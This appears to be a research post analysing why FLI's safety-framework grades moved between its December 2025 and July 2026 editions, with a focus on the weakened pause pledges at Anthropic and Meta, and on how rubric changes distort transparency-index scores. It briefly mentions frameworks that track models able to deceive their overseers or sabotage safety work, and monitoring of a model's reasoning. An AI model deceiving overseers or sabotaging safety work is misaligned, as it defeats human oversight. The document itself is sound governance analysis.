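| Google DeepMind | 2.45 | C | −0.15 to −0.45 | Version 3.1 |
| Meta | 1.62 | C- | +0.08 to +0.38 | Scaling Framework 2 |
| xAI | 1.50 | D | −0.20 to −0.50 | None |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.55 | D- | +0.15 to +0.45 | Has no framework |

Anthropic's rise from a C+ to a B- could be a gain of as little as 0.05 points, which one reviewer on a panel of four or six can produce by raising a grade one step. Meta's minimum gain is almost as small. The panel that gave Anthropic the higher grade also told it to reverse its retreat on pausing, so the grade doesn't mean the reviewers approved of the whole revision.

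Scores also changed at companies that had no new framework. xAI lost at least 0.20 with the same text as before, though it had stopped answering the survey. Alibaba Cloud gained at least 0.15 without publishing anything. A change is evidence about a revision only if it is clearly larger than these, and Google DeepMind's is the most likely to qualify. Its six domain scores exceed the minimums for their letter grades by a total of only about 0.36, or 0.06 on average, so its frameworks score was probably near 2.1, a fall of about 0.35 to 0.4. But xAI's score may have fallen just as far without any revision.

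FLI publishes the evidence files, so it could check how much of this comes from the panel by asking the current reviewers to regrade a few old frameworks alongside the new ones.

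## Pause commitments weakened by 2026, and the grades that followed

Between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of FLI's index, Anthropic and Meta each withdrew a promise to stop work on a dangerous model, and the panel raised both companies' Safety Frameworks grades. It lowered Google DeepMind's grade, although Google DeepMind had dropped its own promise before the December edition. Yet the panel condemned these withdrawals in its written comments. Either the pledges had little weight in the grading, or other factors outweighed them.

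### Four promises to stop

In its July report, the Future of Life Institute names four companies that have weakened or voided their pledges to pause. The table lists the wording quoted or summarised in its grading sheets alongside the Safety Frameworks grades from the last two editions.

| Company | Earlier promise | Wording the panel had in June 2026 | When it changed | Grade, Dec 2025 to Jul 2026 |
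|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Pause scaling or delay release whenever safeguards fall behind | Delay as needed, but only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead | February 2026 | C+ to B- |
| OpenAI | Release only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards | Halt a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards; may relax requirements if a rival lacks them | April 2025 | C+ to C+ |
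| Google DeepMind | "Would put on hold" further work (1.0); a plan that "may involve" doing so (2.0) | None | February and September 2025 | C+ to C |
| Meta | "Stop" at Critical, "Do not release" at High | "Develop with Mitigations" and "Deploy with mitigations" | April 2026 | D+ to C- |

OpenAI's change is the hardest of the four to judge, because FLI compares an old rule about releases with a new one about halting development. The clause about rivals still loosens the framework.

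OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already changed their wording when the panel graded them in December, so those changes can't explain a difference between their December and July grades unless the panel noticed them late. Only Anthropic and Meta weakened a pledge between the two editions, and both received higher grades in July.

xAI is not on FLI's list, and its August 2025 framework stayed in force throughout. It fell from a D+ to a D.

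### Anthropic's versions 3.0 and 3.1

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), Anthropic starts its argument from a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses while others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for.

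The policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry would have to do to keep catastrophic risk low. For a model that could help a moderately resourced team with expert backing build a biological weapon far more damaging than COVID-19, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as its current ASL-3 ones, applied to more kinds of use, and advice to policymakers on detecting such threats early. It recommends that the industry have a strong argument that even well-staffed attackers would be unlikely to cause such a catastrophe with the model. That would probably require security at about level SL4 on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND. GovAI describes SL4 as protection against state-level attackers who want to steal a model's weights. Under the previous version of the policy, this was Anthropic's own future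 standard.

The old pledge was less absolute than many readers assumed. Version 1.0 allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. GovAI points out that version 2 widened this exception. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then press the US government to act.

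The practical difference between the two policies depends on what rivals do.

| Situation | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals apply strong safeguards | Anthropic does too, or pauses | Anthropic aims to meet its industry-wide recommendations |
| Rivals do not, but Anthropic has a significant lead | Anthropic applies its safeguards, or pauses | Anthropic delays as needed |
| Rivals do not, and are level or ahead | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | Anthropic follows its own plan and reports the gap |

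The default changed between versions 2.2 and 3.0, although the rows look alike. Under version 2.2, the strict safeguards applied unless Anthropic could point to a rival without them. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has to meet the recommendations only if it is confident that its rivals are doing so, or if it has a clear lead. Companies rarely know how good each other's security is, and that uncertainty, which used to favour keeping strict safeguards, now counts against requiring them. GovAI adds that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to meet its remaining unilateral commitments.

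Version 3.0 also loosened other parts of the policy. Anthropic no longer sets out safeguards for two levels beyond its current models. It removed the threshold for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job, and its promise to produce an affirmative case at that point that explained how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. It also dropped radiological and nuclear weapons from the policy without explanation.

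However, Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, assessing the overall risk from its public models and from internal ones that could pose significant extra risk. The reports must always cover models that do large-scale research autonomously inside the company. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk rivals already create, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. An outside expert must review any report that covers a "highly capable" model and has significant redactions. Anthropic also added a threshold for models that could sabotage its own safety work, and promised to make a significant effort to match any rival's more effective safeguards if the cost is comparable. It also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

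Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), which followed on 2 April, mainly changed the threshold for automated research. In version 3.0, a model crossed it if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. In version 3.1, the threshold is crossed if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or AI progress is running at double the pace expected without AI's help and automation is a plausible cause.

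Whether the new threshold is tighter depends on how fast effective compute normally grows. In Anthropic's example, it grows 9-fold a year (3x from more computing power, 3x from better algorithms), so two years of growth in one year would be 81-fold (9 × 9). Version 2.0 put the equivalent threshold at roughly a thousandfold, which implies normal growth of about 32-fold a year. If the normal pace is nearer 9 than 32, the new threshold triggers much earlier. But Anthropic now has to judge how fast progress would have been without AI, which nobody can observe.

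### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's safety policy, which SaferAI had marked down for losing detail, also contained no promise to pause development. Version 3.1, from April 2026, did not restore one.

Version 3.1 brought misalignment further into the framework. Google DeepMind merged the risk from AI that automates AI research into the misalignment section. It also turned its exploratory approach to models that reason about deceiving their overseers into a tracked level for "stealth and situational awareness". These terms refer to a model's ability to act unnoticed and to recognise its own circumstances. The level covers significant but not severe harm, so it works as an early warning. If Google DeepMind decides that using such a model internally still carries unacceptable risk, it will add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

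According to the Future of Life Institute, Google DeepMind will still deploy a model externally only after "the appropriate governance function" finds the remaining risk acceptable. The pause commitment has therefore weakened most for development, where nothing obliges the company to stop training. The release rule is also hard to enforce from outside, because no named person or body makes the decision.

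Meta made a larger revision on 7 April 2026, when it replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, which adds loss of control as a third main risk beside cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons. Meta will now publish a preparedness report with each major release and, where appropriate, send authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It names a Chief AI Officer who approves deployments, and it promises to protect employees who report breaches. Meta set a benchmark score for cyberattacks below which a model counts as moderate risk at most, but it disclosed no thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

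Meta's policy now prescribes "Develop with Mitigations" for a Critical model, which leaves more room for interpretation than the old response, "Stop". The new response fits awkwardly with the definition of Critical, because a model can be Critical when its deployment could uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting. Presumably Meta would choose a different setting, such as keeping the model internal.

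xAI's August 2025 text includes a commitment to shut down a system fully until xAI has a more targeted response. But xAI also writes there that the expected benefits of a release may outweigh the risks a benchmark reveals. It defines catastrophic misuse with numbers (more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage), but the Future of Life Institute found no safeguards tied to its test thresholds.

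### Why Anthropic's and Meta's grades rose

The simplest explanation is that detail and governance outweighed the lost pledge, and the grading scale supports this. The Future of Life Institute defines a B as a robust framework with defined thresholds and oversight and only minor gaps, and a C as a basic framework that lacks clear thresholds or governance detail. None of the five grade definitions covers pausing or whether a company can withdraw its promises.

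A reviewer who weighted the rows of FLI's Safety Frameworks evidence sheet evenly would also see more gains than losses. The sheet has thirteen rows per company. Anthropic's Risk Reports supply material for four of them, while its weakened pause commitment appears in only two, one on mitigations and one on company culture, where it is listed after the whistleblowing rules. FLI's staff put the comparison of old and new pause wording under Existential Safety, a separate domain.

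But the panel seems to have given Anthropic credit for some things it already had. The reviewers praised the Responsible Scaling Officer, the third-party checks on compliance with procedures, and the external reviews of Risk Reports. The officer role has existed since version 1.0 of the policy. The Future of Life Institute calls the annual compliance check a positive change, while GovAI lists it among the commitments Anthropic maintained. If GovAI is right, only the external reviews are new, and Anthropic says its current models don't yet require one, though it is piloting them.

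Part of the rise to a B- may reflect new laws in California and Europe rather than anything in version 3.0 of the RSP. The panel also had Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework, which the company wrote to meet legal requirements and which GovAI described in early 2026 as recent. The framework covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which the RSP leaves out, and defines systemic risk using figures of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses. One reviewer praised Anthropic for its "definitions, thresholds, risk tiers, and threat modeling". That praise may refer to the compliance framework, since "risk tiers" is FLI's term for the framework's levels.

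For the companies without a framework, the panel clearly graded practice as well as text, since it raised Alibaba Cloud from an F to a D- for its safety teams. The Safety Frameworks sheet lists no safety team for Alibaba, and the company didn't answer FLI's survey, so the reviewers must have used other parts of the evidence or their own knowledge. DeepSeek signed the same Chinese safety commitments and stayed at an F. Alibaba gained at least 0.15 points this way, three times the smallest gain that would have lifted Anthropic to a B-.

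The survey may have had a similar effect. Meta did not answer it for the December edition but did in 2026, and its grade rose. xAI stopped answering, and its grade fell. The Safety Frameworks sheet draws on the survey for details such as Meta's safety teams, so a reply gives reviewers more to credit. Two companies are weak evidence, and Meta also had a new, fuller framework, but xAI's text was the same both times.

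Averaging could also have hidden a disagreement. Suppose four reviewers graded Anthropic in both editions, starting from its December average of 2.65. One is angry about the pause and lowers the grade by 0.7, from a B- to a C. The average still reaches 2.7, the minimum for a B-, if each of the other three raises theirs by one step of 0.3:

(4 × 2.65 − 0.7 + 3 × 0.3) / 4 = 2.70

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) attributes the harshest published comment, that Anthropic's retreat "has undermined safety frameworks across the board", to one reviewer in its chapter on frameworks but to "reviewers" in the report's key findings. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, an Axios news report on the index, presents it as the panel's view. Most panelists may never have thought the lost pledge was decisive, but outsiders can't check because FLI keeps individual grades confidential.

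The change of panel, in which two members left and Robert Trager joined, is a weaker explanation. A more generous panel would have raised every company's grade, but Google DeepMind's and xAI's both fell, so the explanation works only if the new panel valued different things. Trager also works at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which published the favourable analysis of version 3.0, but that analysis represents only its authors' views, and it isn't known whether he graded frameworks. Axios notes that the panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share significant concerns about advanced AI. Such a panel would probably mark a company down for dropping a pause pledge, so the higher grade is less likely to have come from sympathy with Anthropic's argument.

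Google DeepMind's case needs a separate explanation, since version 3.1 removed no pause promise and added coverage of misalignment. The reviewers criticised unclear decision-making authority and the lack of any audit, but version 3.0 had already dropped the named councils and earned a C+. In the July evidence, under "Update", the Future of Life Institute (FLI) shows how the wording went from "would" to "may" to nothing across four versions. If the panel hadn't seen that comparison in December, it may have marked Google DeepMind down in 2026 for a change made in 2025. This is a guess, but it would explain why FLI tells Google DeepMind to reverse its "backsliding" and gives no such advice to OpenAI or Meta.

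Anthropic's grade most likely rose because of the extra detail and the compliance framework, though the rise may have been as small as 0.05 points. Meta's most likely rose because of the new risk domain and the survey. Neither grade is evidence that the panel considered a weaker pause pledge an improvement.

### Is version 3.0 a loosening?

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. First, the tests didn't produce clear answers. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. A warning based on such evidence would persuade few governments. Second, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth. Third, one company might not be able to build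 the safeguards for the highest levels on its own. RAND calls its strictest security standard, SL5, "currently not possible".

Anthropic could have defined those higher levels to be easy to meet, but it says this would have undermined the policy's intended spirit. In this view, version 3.0 replaces promises the company couldn't keep with ones it can.

Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's work on version 3, doesn't deny that it gives something up, and GovAI quotes him as calling the move away from implied unilateral pauses its biggest change. But the old rules gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold if doing so would trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The public could then get a misleading picture of the risk.

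GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the update but became more positive after studying it. They compare three options Anthropic had when it could not meet its own standards. It could have paused and fallen behind. It could have kept the pledge and used the exception, which would have tempted it to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. Or it could have dropped the pledge openly and reported more, the option they prefer. They also stress that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, so the loosening affects only future ones.

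They still list serious costs, which are close to the panel's objections. Breaking an explicit pledge would have drawn scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic won't face the same reaction if it admits to unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and then justifies the release. It also sets its own goals and judges its own progress, and outside review applies only in narrow conditions.

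Anthropic's own account is another argument against the change. The company says the old RSP pushed it to build better filters against chemical and biological misuse, because the policy required them before a model could launch. It hopes the Roadmap will create the same pressure. But its evidence that the old policy worked comes from a rule that could block a launch, and a public goal that the company can miss creates less pressure than that.

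The sources agree that the wording on pausing became looser. The dispute is over how much the old wording was worth, which depends largely on whether Anthropic would ever have paused. GovAI's analysts already thought a pause was unlikely, so they consider the loss small, but someone who thought the threat of embarrassment would have made Anthropic keep its pledge will consider it large. No rating can settle this, because Anthropic had never had to choose between the pledge and its competitive position.

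Anthropic was following a trend as much as setting one when it weakened its commitments. OpenAI had added its clause about rivals in April 2025, and Google DeepMind had removed its promise that September. Of the four companies, only Meta made its changes after Anthropic, and six weeks is a short time to rewrite a framework in response. GovAI worried that other companies would weaken their commitments without becoming more transparent, but Meta promised more reports when it weakened its own. Anthropic's retreat may still damage other companies' frameworks.

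### After 3 June 2026

The July grades are based on evidence up to 3 June. In the report's introduction, the Future of Life Institute says that Anthropic released Fable 5 in June and that the US Commerce Department ordered the model suspended within days, citing national security. The government later placed similar restrictions on OpenAI's Sol model, and neither action resulted from a safety framework.

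The companies had also begun to speak in favour of pausing together. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute objects that every such call depends on several companies, including American and Chinese ones, stopping at the same time on verifiable terms. None offered to pause first or specified what would start or end a pause. These calls extend the logic of version 3.0 to the whole industry, so they don't restore the pledges the panel wanted back.

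Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July, and in August OpenAI promised to rewrite its safety rules. FLI has not yet graded version 3.4 or any framework resulting from OpenAI's promise. The latest OpenAI text it has graded is the April 2025 framework.

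## How far scores move when only the measuring changes

SaferAI, AI Lab Watch and FLI have not published an old framework's full score on a new rubric, so readers can't tell how much of a change in their scores comes from the rubric. The Foundation Model Transparency Index is better documented, though it covers a different subject, how much AI companies disclose about their models. The researchers at Stanford, Princeton and MIT who run it publish what they change in each edition. The index's average score fell by 17 points between 2024 and 2025, and about 11 of those points came from a change in which companies were scored.

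### Three editions

The index has 100 yes-or-no indicators, and a company gets a point for each one it satisfies. They cover how the company built its main foundation model (a large general-purpose model that other products build on), what the model can do, and how people use it. One indicator is whether the company discloses how much computing power it used for the final training run.

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
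|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | 55 new, 36 reworked, 9 unchanged |
| Evidence | Researchers searched public sources | Companies submitted reports | 7 companies submitted reports, researchers compiled the other 6 |

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) set out to show whether companies become more or less transparent over time, but also announced that later editions would adjust the indicators. In *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) defend such adjustments by citing the Human Development Index. Its makers changed it several times in the 1990s and 2000s, largely because academics criticised it, and people still trust it even though the changes make its editions harder to compare.

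*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) replaced most of the earlier indicators, some of which rewarded useless answers. A company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, however general, but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the last stage of training. A test now needs published code and prompts to count as reproducible. Some indicators also became easier. A company has to name only its five largest data sources in each category, and it can earn a point by saying that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier who has it. The new rubric is probably stricter overall, but nobody has measured by how much.

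### Where the 17 points went

Wan and colleagues list four possible reasons for the fall: different indicators, different companies, different ways of reporting, and real differences in what companies disclosed about their newer models. They don't estimate how much each contributed. The published company scores are enough to calculate how much came from the change in companies.

| | Average | Change |
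|---|---|---|
| All 14 companies, 2024 | 57.9 | |
| The nine companies scored in both years, 2024 | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| The same nine, 2025 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| All 13 companies, 2025 | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Five companies with an average score of 62.6 dropped out after 2024, which lowered the overall average by 2.6 points. Four others joined, and these newcomers lowered it by another 8.5 points. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a web page from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), lists their scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The nine companies scored both times fell by only 6.1 points on average, about a third of the headline figure. FLI has added a company in every edition of its own index, so changes in an industry-wide average of its grades will also partly reflect the added companies.

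The average for the nine also hides large movements in both directions. IBM gained 31 points and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, gained 16, while the other seven lost between 2 and 37. Seven of the nine submitted their own reports in both years, and their average fell only slightly, from 56.0 to 54.1. Most of the overall fall came from the two that didn't submit a report in 2025, Anthropic, which lost 5 points, and Mistral, which lost 37. Mistral's drop also reflects a change in the model the researchers scored, from an open-weights one in 2024 (one whose weights anyone can download) to a closed one in 2025.

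The remaining 6.1 points reflect both the new indicators and real changes in disclosure. To separate the two, the researchers would have to score the 2024 disclosures on the 2025 indicators. That would be awkward for this index, because companies would get zero for leaving out information that the 2024 questions hadn't asked for. Rescoring an old safety framework is fairer, since if it omits a risk that a newer rubric covers, the company had no published commitment on that risk.

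Comparing the nine unchanged indicators is another way to separate the two. Wan and colleagues compare what companies disclosed on them over time, but they give examples rather than a total. Some of these examples would count as lost disclosure under any rubric. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed the size of its training data in 2024 (1.2 trillion tokens, or pieces of text) but not in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named no provider in 2025.

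Yes-or-no scoring can also miss a loss of detail. AI21 said in 2024 that it had trained on 768 chips of one type and 2,048 of another. For its newer model, it reported only a rough total of 1,500 chips and an approximate split between suppliers, but its score on that indicator did not change. Google DeepMind's framework also lost detail in September 2025, and SaferAI's overall percentage for it stayed the same.

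*Transparency in AI Is on the Decline*, the announcement from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, mentions the change in criteria before it reports the fall from 58 to 40. The headline is fair for Meta and OpenAI, because the researchers document specific information that those companies stopped publishing. But the fall in the score greatly exaggerates the decline for the industry as a whole.

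### When companies supply the evidence

The researchers used the same 100 indicators and the same standard for earning a point in 2023 and 2024, but the average score still rose by 21 points. The main change was that companies submitted reports in 2024, whereas in 2023 the researchers had searched for the information themselves. All eight companies scored in both years improved, by 19 points on average.

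Three of the eight were scored with the same rubric and on the same model both times. AI21 rose from 25 to 75, Meta from 54 to 60 and OpenAI from 48 to 49. Most of AI21's gain was a real improvement in disclosure, which is what the index measures, because its report included a lot of information the company had not published before. Wan and colleagues say that new information made up roughly half of AI21's points in 2024. The other half, about 37 points, therefore came from information that was already public, although the researchers had found only 25 points' worth the year before. The difference of about 12 points is a rough estimate of how much a more complete search, or a clearer explanation by the company, can add when nothing else changes.

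An experiment in the 2025 edition suggests that searches miss a lot. For the six companies that didn't submit a report, the researchers gathered public information by hand and also had an AI agent do it. The agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the researchers found information the agent had missed on 8. Not every find would earn a point, but a score based on one person's search depends on how good the search was. SaferAI mostly avoids this problem because it reads only the frameworks, but FLI doesn't because it draws on more sources.

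Companies that submitted their own reports averaged 54 points in 2025, and the six that did not averaged 25. To check whether the second group simply discloses less, the researchers looked at six indicators that depend on something inherently public, such as whether the model's weights are available for download. The companies that submitted reports scored 4.6 out of 6 on these, and the others 3.5. This gap is proportionally much smaller than the one on the full index, so the companies that didn't submit reports are probably less open and also lost points because they didn't submit one. This matters for the trend because the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report fell from 74% to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM.

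The companies' replies also affected the scores. After the first round of scoring in 2025, the researchers sent every company its results, and the corrections and additions that followed raised scores by 9.7 points on average and AI21's by 19. That average gain was larger than the 6.1-point fall for the nine companies with scores in both years.

IBM's record score of 95 shows how a company can tailor its answers to a rubric. In 2025, the researchers gave companies an example of a good answer for each indicator for the first time, and almost all of IBM's answers copied the format. The score also reflects real disclosure, since IBM revealed far more than its competitors, including a cost of about $10 million for its model. But a company that knows the criteria can also write a safety framework to match them, so a rater who sees the score rise should check whether the commitments became stronger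 or just easier to find.

### Would two raters give the same score?

For each edition of the transparency index, two researchers scored every combination of company and indicator independently, then discussed their disagreements. They agreed on 85.2% of the scores in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. The last figure sounds better than it is, because two people can agree by luck. Scores averaged about 31 before the companies replied. Two people who awarded points at random at that rate would still agree on 57% of them:

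0.31² + 0.69² = 0.57

The two researchers covered about three quarters of the distance from there to perfect agreement.

In 2025 the two scorers disagreed on 138 of 1,300 scores, or 10.6 per company. If each disagreement was equally likely to favour either scorer, their totals for a company would typically differ by about 3 points (the square root of 10.6). If the same scorer was stricter every time, the totals would differ by 10.6 points. Their discussion afterwards presumably removed some of this error, but Amazon's drop of 2 points between 2024 and 2025 is still too small to mean much. Meta's drop of 29 is far too large to come from scorer disagreement.

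Raters should agree more easily on yes-or-no indicators than on SaferAI's seven levels or FLI's letter grades. But neither organisation publishes an agreement rate, and AI Lab Watch has only one scorer.

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, from GovAI, would make it possible to measure how closely graders agree. It has seven criteria, each graded separately, and 21 indicators, and it suggests applying the rubric through surveys, Delphi studies and audits. A survey would show how far apart the graders are. In a Delphi study, experts grade separately, read one another's reasons and then grade again. This would probably bring their grades closer together, but two panels could still settle on different grades. An audit would give the grader access to documents the company doesn't publish, so its result might differ from a survey's even for the same framework.

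GovAI's paper also offers a possible formula for combining grades, in which a framework's effectiveness, the company's adherence to it and the assurance it gives outsiders are multiplied together, each with a weight. The weights would have no effect on a company's trend, since in a simple product they multiply every score by the same constant. Multiplying does punish a single low score much more than averaging, and this can reverse the direction of a trend. Suppose, with invented scores from 0 to 1, that a revision weakens a framework's safeguards but makes the company report more:

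| | Effectiveness | Adherence | Assurance | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.128 |
| New version | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.57 | 0.144 |

The revision loosened the framework if its scores are averaged but tightened it if they are multiplied. The choice of method could also decide whether Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy counts as looser or tighter, because that version weakened the pause pledge and added Risk Reports.

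None of the three raters adopted GovAI's rubric, and it is unclear whether anyone else has applied it to successive versions of a framework.

### What a rater would have to publish

To tell whether a company's policy became stricter, readers need the score on each criterion, because totals alone don't let them compare only the criteria that stayed the same. For the 2024 edition of the transparency index, Stanford HAI provides a public repository with every developer's score on each indicator and the reports behind those scores. Detailed scores also help readers catch mistakes. In different passages, the 2025 paper gives Anthropic both 46 and 43 points and Meta both 31 and 28. The published average of 40.69 fits only the higher figures.

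Keeping some indicators unchanged helps only if there are enough of them. Two scorers rating nine companies on nine indicators would produce 81 pairs of scores, and at the 2025 disagreement rate they would initially have differed on about 9 of those pairs.

Separating the effect of policy changes from the effect of rubric changes also requires scoring the old frameworks on the new rubric, and those scores are missing. The transparency index has none for 2025. SaferAI could produce them with fairly little work. Scoring twelve frameworks on 65 criteria took 780 judgments, and adding versions 1.0 and 2.0 of Anthropic's policy would take another 130.

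The same people should score both versions, preferably in the same sitting. All seven people who wrote the 2024 transparency paper also worked on the 2025 edition, but neither paper lists who scored which company. When a panel has to replace members, as FLI's did, the new members can grade a few frameworks their predecessors graded, to show how much stricter or more lenient they are.

Readers need an error range to know which changes in a score to ignore. The transparency index publishes its agreement rate but no range around a company's total. A rater of frameworks could estimate this range by rescoring a few unchanged policies in every round.
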